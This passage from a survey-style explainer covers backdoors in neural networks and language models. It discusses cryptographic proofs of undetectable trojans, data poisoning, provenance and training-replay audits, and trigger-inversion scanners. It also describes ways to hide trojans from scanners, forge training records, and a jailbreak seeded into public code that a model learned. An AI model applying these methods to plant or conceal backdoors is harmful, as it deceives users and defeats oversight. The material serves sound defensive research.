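- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, so a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

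The dishonest trainer changes only how the random numbers in the first layer are drawn. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the resulting models are so similar to honest ones that no inspector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than about

$$
\sqrt{m/n},
$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses a million inputs into 100 numbers, this comes to one percentage point. That is no practical help to a user with a single model to judge. It is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, however, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an inspector can gain an edge of about this size simply by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights.

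The guarantee is also weak when the compression is mild. To show that such networks can be useful, the team trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes. Its first layer compressed each picture's 784 pixels into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output correctly identified about 89% of the test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. But the square root of 256/784 is 0.57, so the rough formula would allow a gap of 57 percentage points between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The team left a precise estimate for future work.

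The key holder gains a narrower ability than in the bank example. Adding the key to any input produces a distant input for which the network gives almost the same output, but the key holder cannot choose that output. This could still do harm by causing false matches in a system that compares the network's outputs to decide whether two items match. It would be of little direct use to an attacker who wants a loan approved or a stop sign misread.

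If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs. In small single-layer experiments, using the key brought two outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best of three search algorithms could. Those trojans were too strong for the guarantee against unlimited computing power to apply, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient inspector could find them.

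Goldwasser and colleagues had not checked whether the key to their random-features trojan gave its holder any advantage over people without it. Bogdanov and colleagues criticise this omission and argue that the key gives no advantage, because someone without it can efficiently produce stronger misleading inputs than the key provides. The trojan is still undetectable, but it adds little to the danger. No efficient inspector can tell the trojaned network from an honest one, so the attack that works without the key should also work on honest networks of this type.

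### Obfuscated networks and ordinary image classifiers

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) tried to extend white-box undetectability to a wider range of networks by using *indistinguishability obfuscation*. This technique rewrites a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A company might obfuscate a network to protect trade secrets or private training data. They prove that if honest trainers did this, a dishonest trainer could plant a trojan that no efficient white-box inspector would detect. Unlike with the random-features trojan, someone who saw this one in use would not learn its key.

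The condition about honest trainers limits what the result means for users today. Indistinguishability obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. An obfuscated network from a supplier would stand out among ordinary ones, and a user could reject it for that reason alone. The version for language models also requires a reliable way to hide messages in natural-looking text.

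In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to the ones people download. They planted backdoors in ordinary trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, and added random noise to the weights to hide the changes. On one standard set of images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Three existing scanners did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0. If sparse PCA is as computationally hard as researchers believe, no efficient inspector can tell such a backdoored classifier from a clean one with the same kind of noise.

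That comparison is the weak point, because developers do not normally add noise to a finished classifier. The theorem leaves open whether a user could notice the noise and become suspicious. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points, which a user might notice if the original developer had published the classifier's accuracy. A user with a copy of the original file could also compare the two files.

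### How far the proofs reach

The table sets out what each construction covers and what its secrecy depends on.

| Construction | Networks covered | Inspector it defeats | What its secrecy depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier | Black-box, efficient | One-way functions |
| Tampered random features | One hidden layer of fixed random weights | White-box, efficient | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
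| Obfuscation | Any network, if honest trainers obfuscate theirs too | White-box, efficient | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Tampered compressing layer | Deep networks that meet three constraints | White-box, unlimited computing | No unproved assumption, but a small error remains |
| Edits masked by noise | Trained image classifiers, compared with noisy clean ones | White-box, efficient | Sparse PCA |

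An ordinary large language model does not meet the conditions for any of the white-box results. Its developer trains the first layer along with the rest, does not obfuscate the network and does not add masking noise. No theorem shows that white-box inspection of such models must fail in general, or that it must succeed.

The closest result for transformers, the networks behind today's language models, is a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic operations directly into a model's weights. They aimed for a weaker property than undetectability. A defender without the key cannot find an input that triggers the trojan, but might still notice something unusual in the weights.

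All of these constructions also require an attacker who controls the training or can change the finished weights, such as a dishonest contractor or someone who uploads altered checkpoints. Someone who can only edit Wikipedia or post comments on web pages could not use them.

### Why poisoning is harder to hide

Goldwasser and colleagues themselves doubt that an attacker could achieve white-box undetectability by poisoning alone. Poisoning data changes the weights only indirectly, so the attacker has little control over the traces this leaves. Goldwasser and colleagues cite methods that have found such traces as statistical patterns, and Choudhary and colleagues cite more recent work with similar findings. But some of these methods need the training examples as well as the model, and most users of open-weight models don't have those examples.

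Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved part of this intuition. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers, and the rule reaches the model only through the labels on the poisoned examples. Training then has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will fail to install it.

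Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was in the upper half of its range. A hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. For the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

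Kaneko also tried three published attacks designed to evade scanners. Their triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Given enough examples, the defender reconstructed each trigger rule about as accurately as the attacker had installed it.

To apply the theorem, a defender needs inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers, but a user deciding whether to accept a model has no known triggers before an incident. Kaneko also distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a trojan exists. The theorem is most useful after an attack, when an organisation has logs of the inputs that caused it and wants to block others like them.

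Kaneko tested one way of getting examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the input, and the defender used an existing method to search for candidate triggers. When the trigger had one or two strings, this worked almost as well as having the true labels. It needed more examples as the number of strings grew, and with ten strings most runs failed. The search was also easier than a real one, because the defender knew which sentence the trojan would produce and a user examining an unfamiliar model would not.

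The theorem also does not cover attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves to carry information about the secret, or who combine poisoning with other kinds of tampering. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used either method to make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover, but the theorem does not rule one out.

### Failing to certify and failing to catch

To certify that a model is clean, a user would have to rule out every trojan that anyone could have planted, including the best-hidden ones. If even one undetectable trojan can be built for a type of model, a user who has only the model cannot do this. The user can still catch a trojan with a method that works against the one present, and most attackers may not use the best-hidden kind. The cheap attacks that security companies have demonstrated rely on ordinary fine-tuning with poisoned examples, and nobody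 has proved that those attacks are undetectable.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a trojan. They are right in that no inspection can reduce the risk to zero, but their theorems do not show how large it is, which depends on who trained the model and what they had to gain. Some defences can still help. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to remove trojans without detecting them, if the correct answers follow a sufficiently regular pattern.

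*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion using statistics instead of cryptography. It proves that no detection method can work against all attackers without assuming something about them, except when the data can take only a very small number of values. It adds that detection can still succeed in specific situations, as it has in published experiments. Every useful scanner therefore depends on some assumption about what the attacker did, whether or not its makers state it. A scan that finds nothing is evidence only against trojans that fit that assumption.

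A user may also be able to catch a trojan when it is triggered. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker is given a clean function and a randomly chosen trigger. They must produce a trojaned function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a share *ε* of all inputs. The defender then sees either the clean function with a random input or the trojaned function with the trigger, and has to say which.

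The defender's strategy is to collect the function's answers on random inputs, learn a fresh function from them, and compare the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. If the trigger is rare, the random inputs almost never include anything the attacker changed, so the fresh function gives the original answer and the disagreement exposes the trojan. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing, a defender can win almost every time exactly when

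$$
\varepsilon \ll \frac{1}{d},
$$

where *d* is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible a type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination.

A rare trigger is therefore hard to find by testing but easier, in principle, to recognise when it appears. A trigger that appears in one of 10²⁵ inputs would satisfy the condition even if *d* were in the trillions. But the general strategy takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues give an efficient version for types of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of moderate size.

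The random choice of trigger also favours the defender. Real attackers usually choose their own trigger, and Christiano and colleagues note that hiding a trojan would be too easy if the attacker in their game could do the same.

Decision trees are one case where a defender can do much better by looking at how a model reaches its answer. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions. If the trees are of moderate size and all inputs are equally likely, a trigger input has to follow an unusually long chain of questions, so the defender only needs to check the length of the chain. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a trigger in neural networks.

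Knowing how a model was built can also help a defender detect a trigger. In Christiano and colleagues' proof that general circuits are indefensible, the attacker builds the trojaned function from a secret key and then hides part of that key. A defender with the complete key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training data and the rest of the training process might likewise be enough to expose a trigger hidden in the finished weights.

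## Checking a model's origin and how it was trained

Inspecting a finished model cannot rule out every trojan, so users also check where the model came from and how its developer made it. This is an attempt to regain some control over a training process they did not run. The evidence ranges from a signature that a computer can check in minutes to a complete retraining that takes as much computation as the original run.

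| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the weights | The file is the one the signer released | Everything that happened before signing | Minutes of computing |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software the supplier says it used | Whether the list is complete, and whether the items on it are clean | Record-keeping by the supplier |
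| Published data summary | The main sources of the data | Individual documents | A few hours of reading |
| Full dataset and checkpoints | Every document the developer says it used | Whether those documents produced these weights, until someone replays the training | Storage, and computing for any replay |
| Retraining | What the declared data and code produce | Whether the declared data contain poison | As much as the original run |

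### Signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model, a developer computes a *hash* of its files, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit, and signs the hash with a secret key. The user recomputes the hash from the download and checks the signature with the developer's public key. This exposes any change made to the files after signing, even one as small as the edits in *TrojanMaxxing*.

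A signature can only show that a model has not changed since it was signed. A developer can deliberately sign a trojaned model, or unknowingly sign one whose training data someone else poisoned. The user also has to get the public key from a source the attacker does not control. Otherwise, the attacker can alter the file, sign it with their own key, and give the user the matching public key.

The original signature does not cover fine-tuned or compressed versions, because their files differ from the original. This matters most for open-weight models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that these models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. This makes it easier for a single participant to introduce a harmful behaviour and harder to work out who is responsible.

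A bill of materials records the chain of versions behind a model. Software companies already use such lists to record the components of a program. For a model, the list would name the base model, datasets, adapters and training code, ideally with a hash for each. It is most useful when someone finds poisoned examples in a public dataset, because an organisation can then look up which of its models used that dataset. It offers little protection against a dishonest supplier, who would leave the poisoned examples off the list.

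### Data summaries and fully published datasets

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Users can learn from it whether a developer relied on web crawls, which outsiders can poison, or on licensed collections, which are harder for outsiders to reach. But they cannot use it to find a small set of poisoned documents, and 250 were enough to implant a trojan in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

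A few developers publish their models' weights, training data and training recipe. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia among these models. The developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM release the weights but only partial information about the data.

Anyone with the full dataset can search it for a suspicious phrase and find the documents that contain it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe a 2025 case where this would have helped. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 later learned from it a way for users to get past its safety training. Banerjee and Aarne call this an attack in the wild, which seems to conflict with Reese and colleagues' statement in January 2026 that they knew of no hidden triggers in the wild. Without the training data, outsiders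 cannot check directly whether DeepSeek trained on that text.

Publishing a dataset does not prove that it produced the weights. A developer could publish a clean dataset but also train on a few hundred other documents. To detect this, someone has to repeat at least part of the training.

### Rebuilding a program and rebuilding a model

Software engineers have faced a similar problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture called "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He described an attack on a compiler, a program that turns readable source code into something a computer can run. The altered compiler added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this alteration, so Thompson described a second one, which inserted both alterations whenever the compiler compiled a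 new version of itself. The attacker could then restore the clean source code. Any compiler built from that code with the altered compiler would still carry the attack, and nobody could find it by reading the source.

David A. Wheeler later developed a remedy called *diverse double-compiling*. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, and uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match its executable bit for bit. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to avoid detection. Many software projects now use a simpler check, in which several people compile the same source code and confirm that they get identical files.

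A model is a little like a program compiled from its training data and training code. It may inherit problems from earlier models, as a compiler can from the compiler that built it. Other models generated much of the training text for *K2-Horizon*, so a full check of its origin would have to include those models too.

A model is harder to check by retraining than software is by recompiling. Compiling the same code twice can produce identical files, but two untampered training runs from different random starts end with different weights. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that both results are equally valid, so there is no single correct answer to compare against. Retraining also costs far more than compiling, and would cost millions of dollars for a model like Olmo 3.

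The biggest difference from Thompson's attack is that a poisoned model's source, its training data, may itself contain the attack. In Thompson's case the source code was clean and only the compiled program was malicious, so rebuilding from that source removes the problem. Training a new model on the same data removes anything a dishonest contractor added separately from the data, but it may reproduce the same trojan.

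### Replaying part of a training run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a cheaper check, in which a verifier repeats only selected parts of the training. Their main aims were to settle disputes over who owned a model and to check work done by outside computers. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, adapted the idea to companies that fine-tune models for clients. With the safeguards that later researchers added, the procedure goes like this:

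1. The trainer commits to the data, code and settings by handing over their hashes, so nobody can swap them later without being noticed.
2. The trainer and verifier agree on a *random seed*, the number from which a program generates the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and records its hash and the data used since the last one.
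4. When training ends, the trainer hands over a hash of the whole record, which seals it.
5. The verifier then picks some segments, the stretches between checkpoints, at random.
6. For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The checkpoints have to contain more than the weights. Xia and colleagues point out that, to repeat a training step, the verifier also needs the training software's running averages of earlier adjustments, its position in the data and the state of its random number generator.

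The verifier must also check that the last checkpoint matches the delivered file and that the first matches the agreed seed. If the trainer started from an existing model, Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for that model and any model before it. Otherwise a trainer could pass by starting with trojaned weights and carrying out every later step honestly.

Suppose the verifier re-runs each segment with a probability of 5% and the trainer has tampered with *k* segments. The chance of catching at least one of them is

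$$
P(\text{catch}) = 1-(1-0.05)^k .
$$

If the trainer tampered with one segment, the verifier has a 5% chance of detecting it. The chance rises to about 64% with 20 tampered segments and passes 95% only with 59. Replaying untouched segments doesn't reveal the tampering, because if the trainer tampered once and then continued honestly from the altered weights, every later segment replays correctly.

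An attacker might need only one segment of training to plant a trojan. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained 420,000 tokens, and OPEN-1B, the model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, was trained on about 4.7 million tokens at each step. The poisoned documents would therefore fit into less than a tenth of one step. But Souly and colleagues scattered them through the training data, and poison packed into one step might work less well.

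Xia and colleagues tried to detect more altered steps by checking unusual steps more often. The trainer reports the model's error and the size of the weight change at each step, and the verifier samples more heavily from steps where these numbers look odd. In 200-step fine-tuning runs on a 7-billion-weight model, the most unusual steps included 9 of the 15 in which the team had changed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. They included only 1 of the 15 in which the team had skipped the update.

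On a smaller model, this method took 49% and 67% less time than uniform sampling in two tests with altered learning rates. It took 38% more time when it missed the skipped updates. The team set the number of checks using where they knew the tampering was, which a real verifier would not know. They did not test whether the method finds the step where someone planted a trojan, and a careful attacker would try to make that step look ordinary.

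### Rounding differences and forged records

The comparison in the last step of the procedure is difficult because computers round the result of almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most training, splits a long sum among thousands of small units, and different types of GPU split it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same network on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software and random seed, but the runs still diverged from one another.

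Jia and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the verifier's weights *W′* are close enough to the trainer's weights *W*:

$$
d(W', W) \le \delta .
$$

Here *d* measures distance and *δ* is the tolerance. If *δ* is too small, the verifier rejects honest trainers, and if it is too large, a dishonest trainer can hide changes within it.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined attacks on this scheme in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. In an earlier attack, the attacker took a stolen model and invented a series of checkpoints leading to it, each differing from the last by no more than the tolerance allowed. This worked only when the tolerance was generous (in one experiment, the weights could differ by 10% after 100 steps), and a verifier could stop it by asking for more frequent checkpoints. Fang and colleagues then found attacks that took less computation and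 did not depend on such a lenient verifier.

Fang and colleagues also found a weakness in how Jia and colleagues chose segments. To save time, the original verifier checked only the largest weight changes in each pass through the data. An attacker who knows this rule can control which segments are checked, which is a good reason to choose at least some of them at random. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how deep networks train.

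Those attackers wanted to claim a model without paying to train it. Someone planting a trojan may be willing to pay for the whole training run and more, and only needs to hide a small change. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that their replay-based method cannot detect small changes to the weights, which an attacker could use to plant a trojan.

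Researchers have since found ways to remove the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer calculate at higher precision than the final model needs, round the results and record the rounding decisions that another machine might make differently. The verifier copies those decisions. The method produced identical weights on all three types of GPU, for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half where the disagreement began, and so on. For a run of 85,000 steps, about 17 comparisons would identify the first step where they disagree.

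OPEN-1B is the largest demonstration of exact replay for a whole pre-training run. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, fixing the order of every sum in the training. They published the dataset, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip and should get the same bits.

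Training OPEN-1B took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, about five times slower than with standard software. The team had the resources to train on only about a tenth of the text used for a comparable OLMo model, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on benchmarks. Replaying the entire run on one ordinary machine is not feasible, so the team hopes many volunteers will each check a few of its roughly 85,000 steps. The volunteers also have to trust the software that performs the calculations, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If the volunteers cannot examine it, they are in much the same position as the users of Thompson's compiler.

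### Catching data the trainer did not declare

Choi and colleagues tried to reduce replay by testing for memorization. They found that language models briefly do better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they have not trained on. A verifier can sample a small part of the text recorded for a segment and check whether the model's error on it fell at the right checkpoint.

This test detected when trainers had skipped some of the data they claimed to have used or had joined two different training runs. Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The experiments used language models with up to 1 billion weights.

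A trainer could insert a trojan by using every declared document and adding some others. The verifier does not know what the extra documents are, so it cannot test whether the model memorized them. Replaying the training can reveal that documents were added. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of text from a different source to one segment, the replayed weights differed noticeably from the recorded ones. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go undetected unless the verifier happened to replay those segments, and that their method cannot yet detect inserted trojans.

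*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes the same objection to memory tests and combines random replay with a record of every update. At each step, the software projects the weights onto a fixed set of directions and stores a hash of the result. The hash at the end of one step must match the hash at the start of the next, which makes it hard to change the weights unnoticed between steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the largest model's training time. The practical version relies on an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine, and the user would have to accept Liu and Sharma's assumption that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour.

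### Choosing the random numbers together

A replay uses the same random numbers as the original training, so it will reproduce any trojan hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can plant a trojan this way without tampering with the data or code. The verifier therefore needs to know how the trainer obtained its random numbers.

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the seed is a hash of the whole dataset and a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, which prevents the trainer from drawing random numbers from a secretly altered source. The trainer also cannot design examples for a particular place in the run, because changing one character in one document produces an entirely different order.

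The trainer can still shop around for a favourable seed, though. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a harmless edit to any document gives the trainer another 4.3 billion to try. Generating the seed jointly solves this. The trainer commits to the dataset and to a secret number *r*ₜ by sending their hashes. The verifier replies with a random number *r*ᵥ, and the trainer then reveals *r*ₜ. The seed is

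$$
s = H(h_D,\; r_t,\; r_v),
$$

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᴅ is the hash of the dataset. The trainer cannot change its number after seeing the verifier's, and the verifier chooses without knowing the trainer's. As long as one of them picks at random, neither can steer the result. The trainer's share protects later users from a dishonest verifier.

The two sides also need a rule for restarts, or the trainer could keep abandoning runs and asking for new seeds until it gets one it likes. The rule cannot forbid restarts, because honest trainers need them too, as in *K2-Horizon*.

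The choice of which segments to replay needs similar protection, because a trainer who knew it in advance could tamper with the other segments. Xia and colleagues' design chooses segments using random numbers that a public service releases at fixed times, and it uses only numbers released after the trainer has sealed the record. Their working prototype, however, generated the numbers locally.

### Proofs that keep the data and weights secret

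A verifier who replays training has to see the data and weights, and many companies will not allow this. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a trainer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the numbers in it. The trainer first commits to the weights and data, then expresses each training step as a very large set of equations. The proof shows that the trainer knows values that satisfy all of these equations. The verifier can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow.

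Early work proved the training of small networks. *zkDL* (2023) was the first specialised zero-knowledge system for deep learning training. Newer systems focus on fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which takes less computation to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers all the calculations in a fine-tuning step, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties the proof to a declared dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model scores on text chosen by an auditor, without proving the training steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the computational overhead of many such systems and includes the figures for *VeriLoRA* given below.

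| System | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One training step | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | One evaluation of a finished model | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
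| *zkLLMPoT* | One evaluation of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The systems used different hardware and settings, so the times are only a rough guide. A *VeriLoRA* proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. At 249 seconds a step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days, which some clients might pay for. Proving a pre-training run of 85,000 steps would take about eight months even if each step took no longer to prove than a LoRA step. It would take far longer in practice because pre-training changes every weight.

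A proof of LoRA fine-tuning also covers only the adapter. LoRA keeps the base model's weights fixed, and the proof is just as valid if those weights already contain a trojan.

*zkLLMPoT* needs less computation because it certifies a model's test score rather than how the model was trained. Its reported times are sums of separate measurements of the main operations, not timings of one complete proof. More importantly, a certified score, like any other test score, can miss a backdoor if the auditor's text does not contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the score as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

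Special hardware is a faster way to keep the data secret. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. The user has to trust the manufacturer, and Srivastava and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

### A correct record of poisoned data

All of these methods check whether the trainer did what it declared. Suppose a stranger gets 250 poisoned documents into a web crawl and an honest developer trains on that crawl. The model may have a trojan even though the developer's signature is valid, the published dataset is complete, every segment replays exactly, and a zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would be correct. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case from the attacks that *ReplayAudit* is meant to catch.

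A complete audit identifies the documents a model was trained on, but somebody still has to find out what is in them, and OPEN-1B's 400 billion tokens are far too many for people to read. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a complete audit lets people be certain which biases a model may have.

A verified record narrows down who could have tampered with the model. If every step checks out and the two sides generated the seed together, the trainer did not add secret examples, alter the weights or tamper with the random numbers. The best-hidden trojans need that kind of control. Only someone who could influence the declared data, including the trainer, could still have attacked the model. The user also knows exactly which documents shaped the model, but has no evidence yet that they are clean.

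## Scanning a classifier for trojans

Anyone who has a model's files can run a scanner on them, even without a record of the model's training. Researchers have tested scanners most thoroughly on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign.

Most of these scanners use one of two approaches. *Trigger inversion* reconstructs a possible trigger by searching for an input feature that forces a particular answer. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical signs of a trojan in the weights, without running the model on inputs. Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was more successful in the TrojAI programme's tests, especially as the models grew. However, it needs far more computing.

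Researchers often summarise a scanner's accuracy with the *AUC*. The scanner gives every model a suspicion score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect scanner gives 1.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

A small sticker can be enough to make a trojaned network classify every traffic sign as a speed limit, while a clean network would require repainting a large part of each picture. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a scanner for image classifiers that looks for this difference.

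The scanner builds a candidate trigger from a pattern and a mask. The pattern Δ contains the trigger's colours, and the mask *m* sets how strongly they replace the original picture at each pixel, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete replacement). Pixel *i* of the altered picture *x′* is

$$
x'_i = (1-m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\Delta_i .
$$

For each class *t*, the scanner searches for the mask and pattern that solve

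$$
\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \ell\bigl(t,\, f(x')\bigr) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X .
$$

Here *X* is a set of clean pictures and *f*(*x′*) is the network's output for an altered one. The loss *ℓ* is small when the network classifies the altered picture as *t*. The second term, |*m*|, is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and *λ* sets the strength of that penalty. Wang and colleagues adjusted *λ* during the search so that the trigger made the network classify more than 99% of the clean pictures as *t*. The search needs white-box access because it uses the weights to calculate how small changes to the mask or pattern would affect the loss.

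After repeating this for every class, the scanner has one mask size per class and checks whether any of them is unusually small. For a mask of size *s*, the anomaly index is

$$
I = \frac{|s - M|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}},
$$

where *M* is the median of all the mask sizes and MAD, the *median absolute deviation*, is the median of their distances from *M*. The constant makes the result comparable with a number of standard deviations if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

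Suppose a network has ten classes, with mask sizes of 20, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 97.5. The distances from it are 77.5, 17.5, 12.5, 7.5, 2.5, 2.5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5 and 22.5, and their median is 12.5. The index of the first class is therefore

$$
\frac{77.5}{1.4826 \times 12.5} \approx 4.2 ,
$$

and the scanner flags it as the likely target of a trojan. No other class has an index above 1.3. The median works better here than the mean because one extreme value hardly moves it. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first class would be only about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, because its own small mask widens the spread.

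Wang and colleagues tested the scanner on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned network had a class with an index above 3, and no clean network had one above 2. The scanner also flagged clean classes in two of the trojaned networks. In one, a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged 23 clean classes along with the right one. A normal distribution would put about 29 classes that far below the median by chance, although the clean version of this network had none.

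The reconstructed trigger can differ from the one the attacker planted. In the four networks the team trojaned by poisoning, it was in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar. The other two networks came from researchers who had designed their triggers to excite particular neurons. In these, the scanner found triggers six to eleven times smaller than the originals, in a different part of the picture. All six reconstructed triggers worked more than 97.5% of the time. A user who finds such a trigger can therefore demonstrate the target behaviour, but cannot assume that blocking that pattern would stop the attacker.

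Searching every class is slow. Scanning the face recogniser took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimate that more complicated networks could take up to 17 days. They cut the face recogniser's scan to 1.3 hours by stopping each search early, then finishing the search only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison.

### Triggers that need a different search

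This search works best when the trigger is small and affects pictures of every class. An attacker can instead make a trigger that works on only one class, such as one that makes the network read stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect other signs. The scanner then has to try every pair of original and target classes. A network that recognises 43 kinds of sign would need 1,806 searches instead of 43. Reese and colleagues describe K-Arm, a scanner that saves time by concentrating on the classes whose masks are shrinking fastest, while occasionally trying the others. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known scanners that search every class.

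A trigger can also cover the whole picture. TrojAI used photo filters, such as a sepia tone, as triggers, and a small mask can't reproduce these. Other scanners instead search for a transformation of the picture or a pattern in the network's internal values. In models that answer questions about pictures, a trojan can require one trigger in the picture and another in the question. When researchers searched for both triggers at once, the AUC on such models rose from 0.6 to 0.92.

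Text poses a different problem, because a program cannot change one word into another by small steps. The scanner PICCOLO replaces an unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It can adjust these probabilities gradually until the classifier makes the mistake being tested for. This gives a list of likely trigger words rather than an exact phrase, so PICCOLO then checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. In tests on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them trojaned, its AUC was around 0.9.

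A well-informed attacker can choose a kind of trigger that a given search does not cover, or interfere with the search itself. Reese and colleagues describe a training method, GRASP, that changes how the network responds to inputs close to the trigger. A search guided by small changes to the input then no longer finds the trigger, though the trojan still works.

Searches also often flag clean models as trojaned, because some models learn trigger-like weaknesses, known as *natural trojans*, from ordinary data. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and teams had to write filters to remove them.

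### Training a detector on other models

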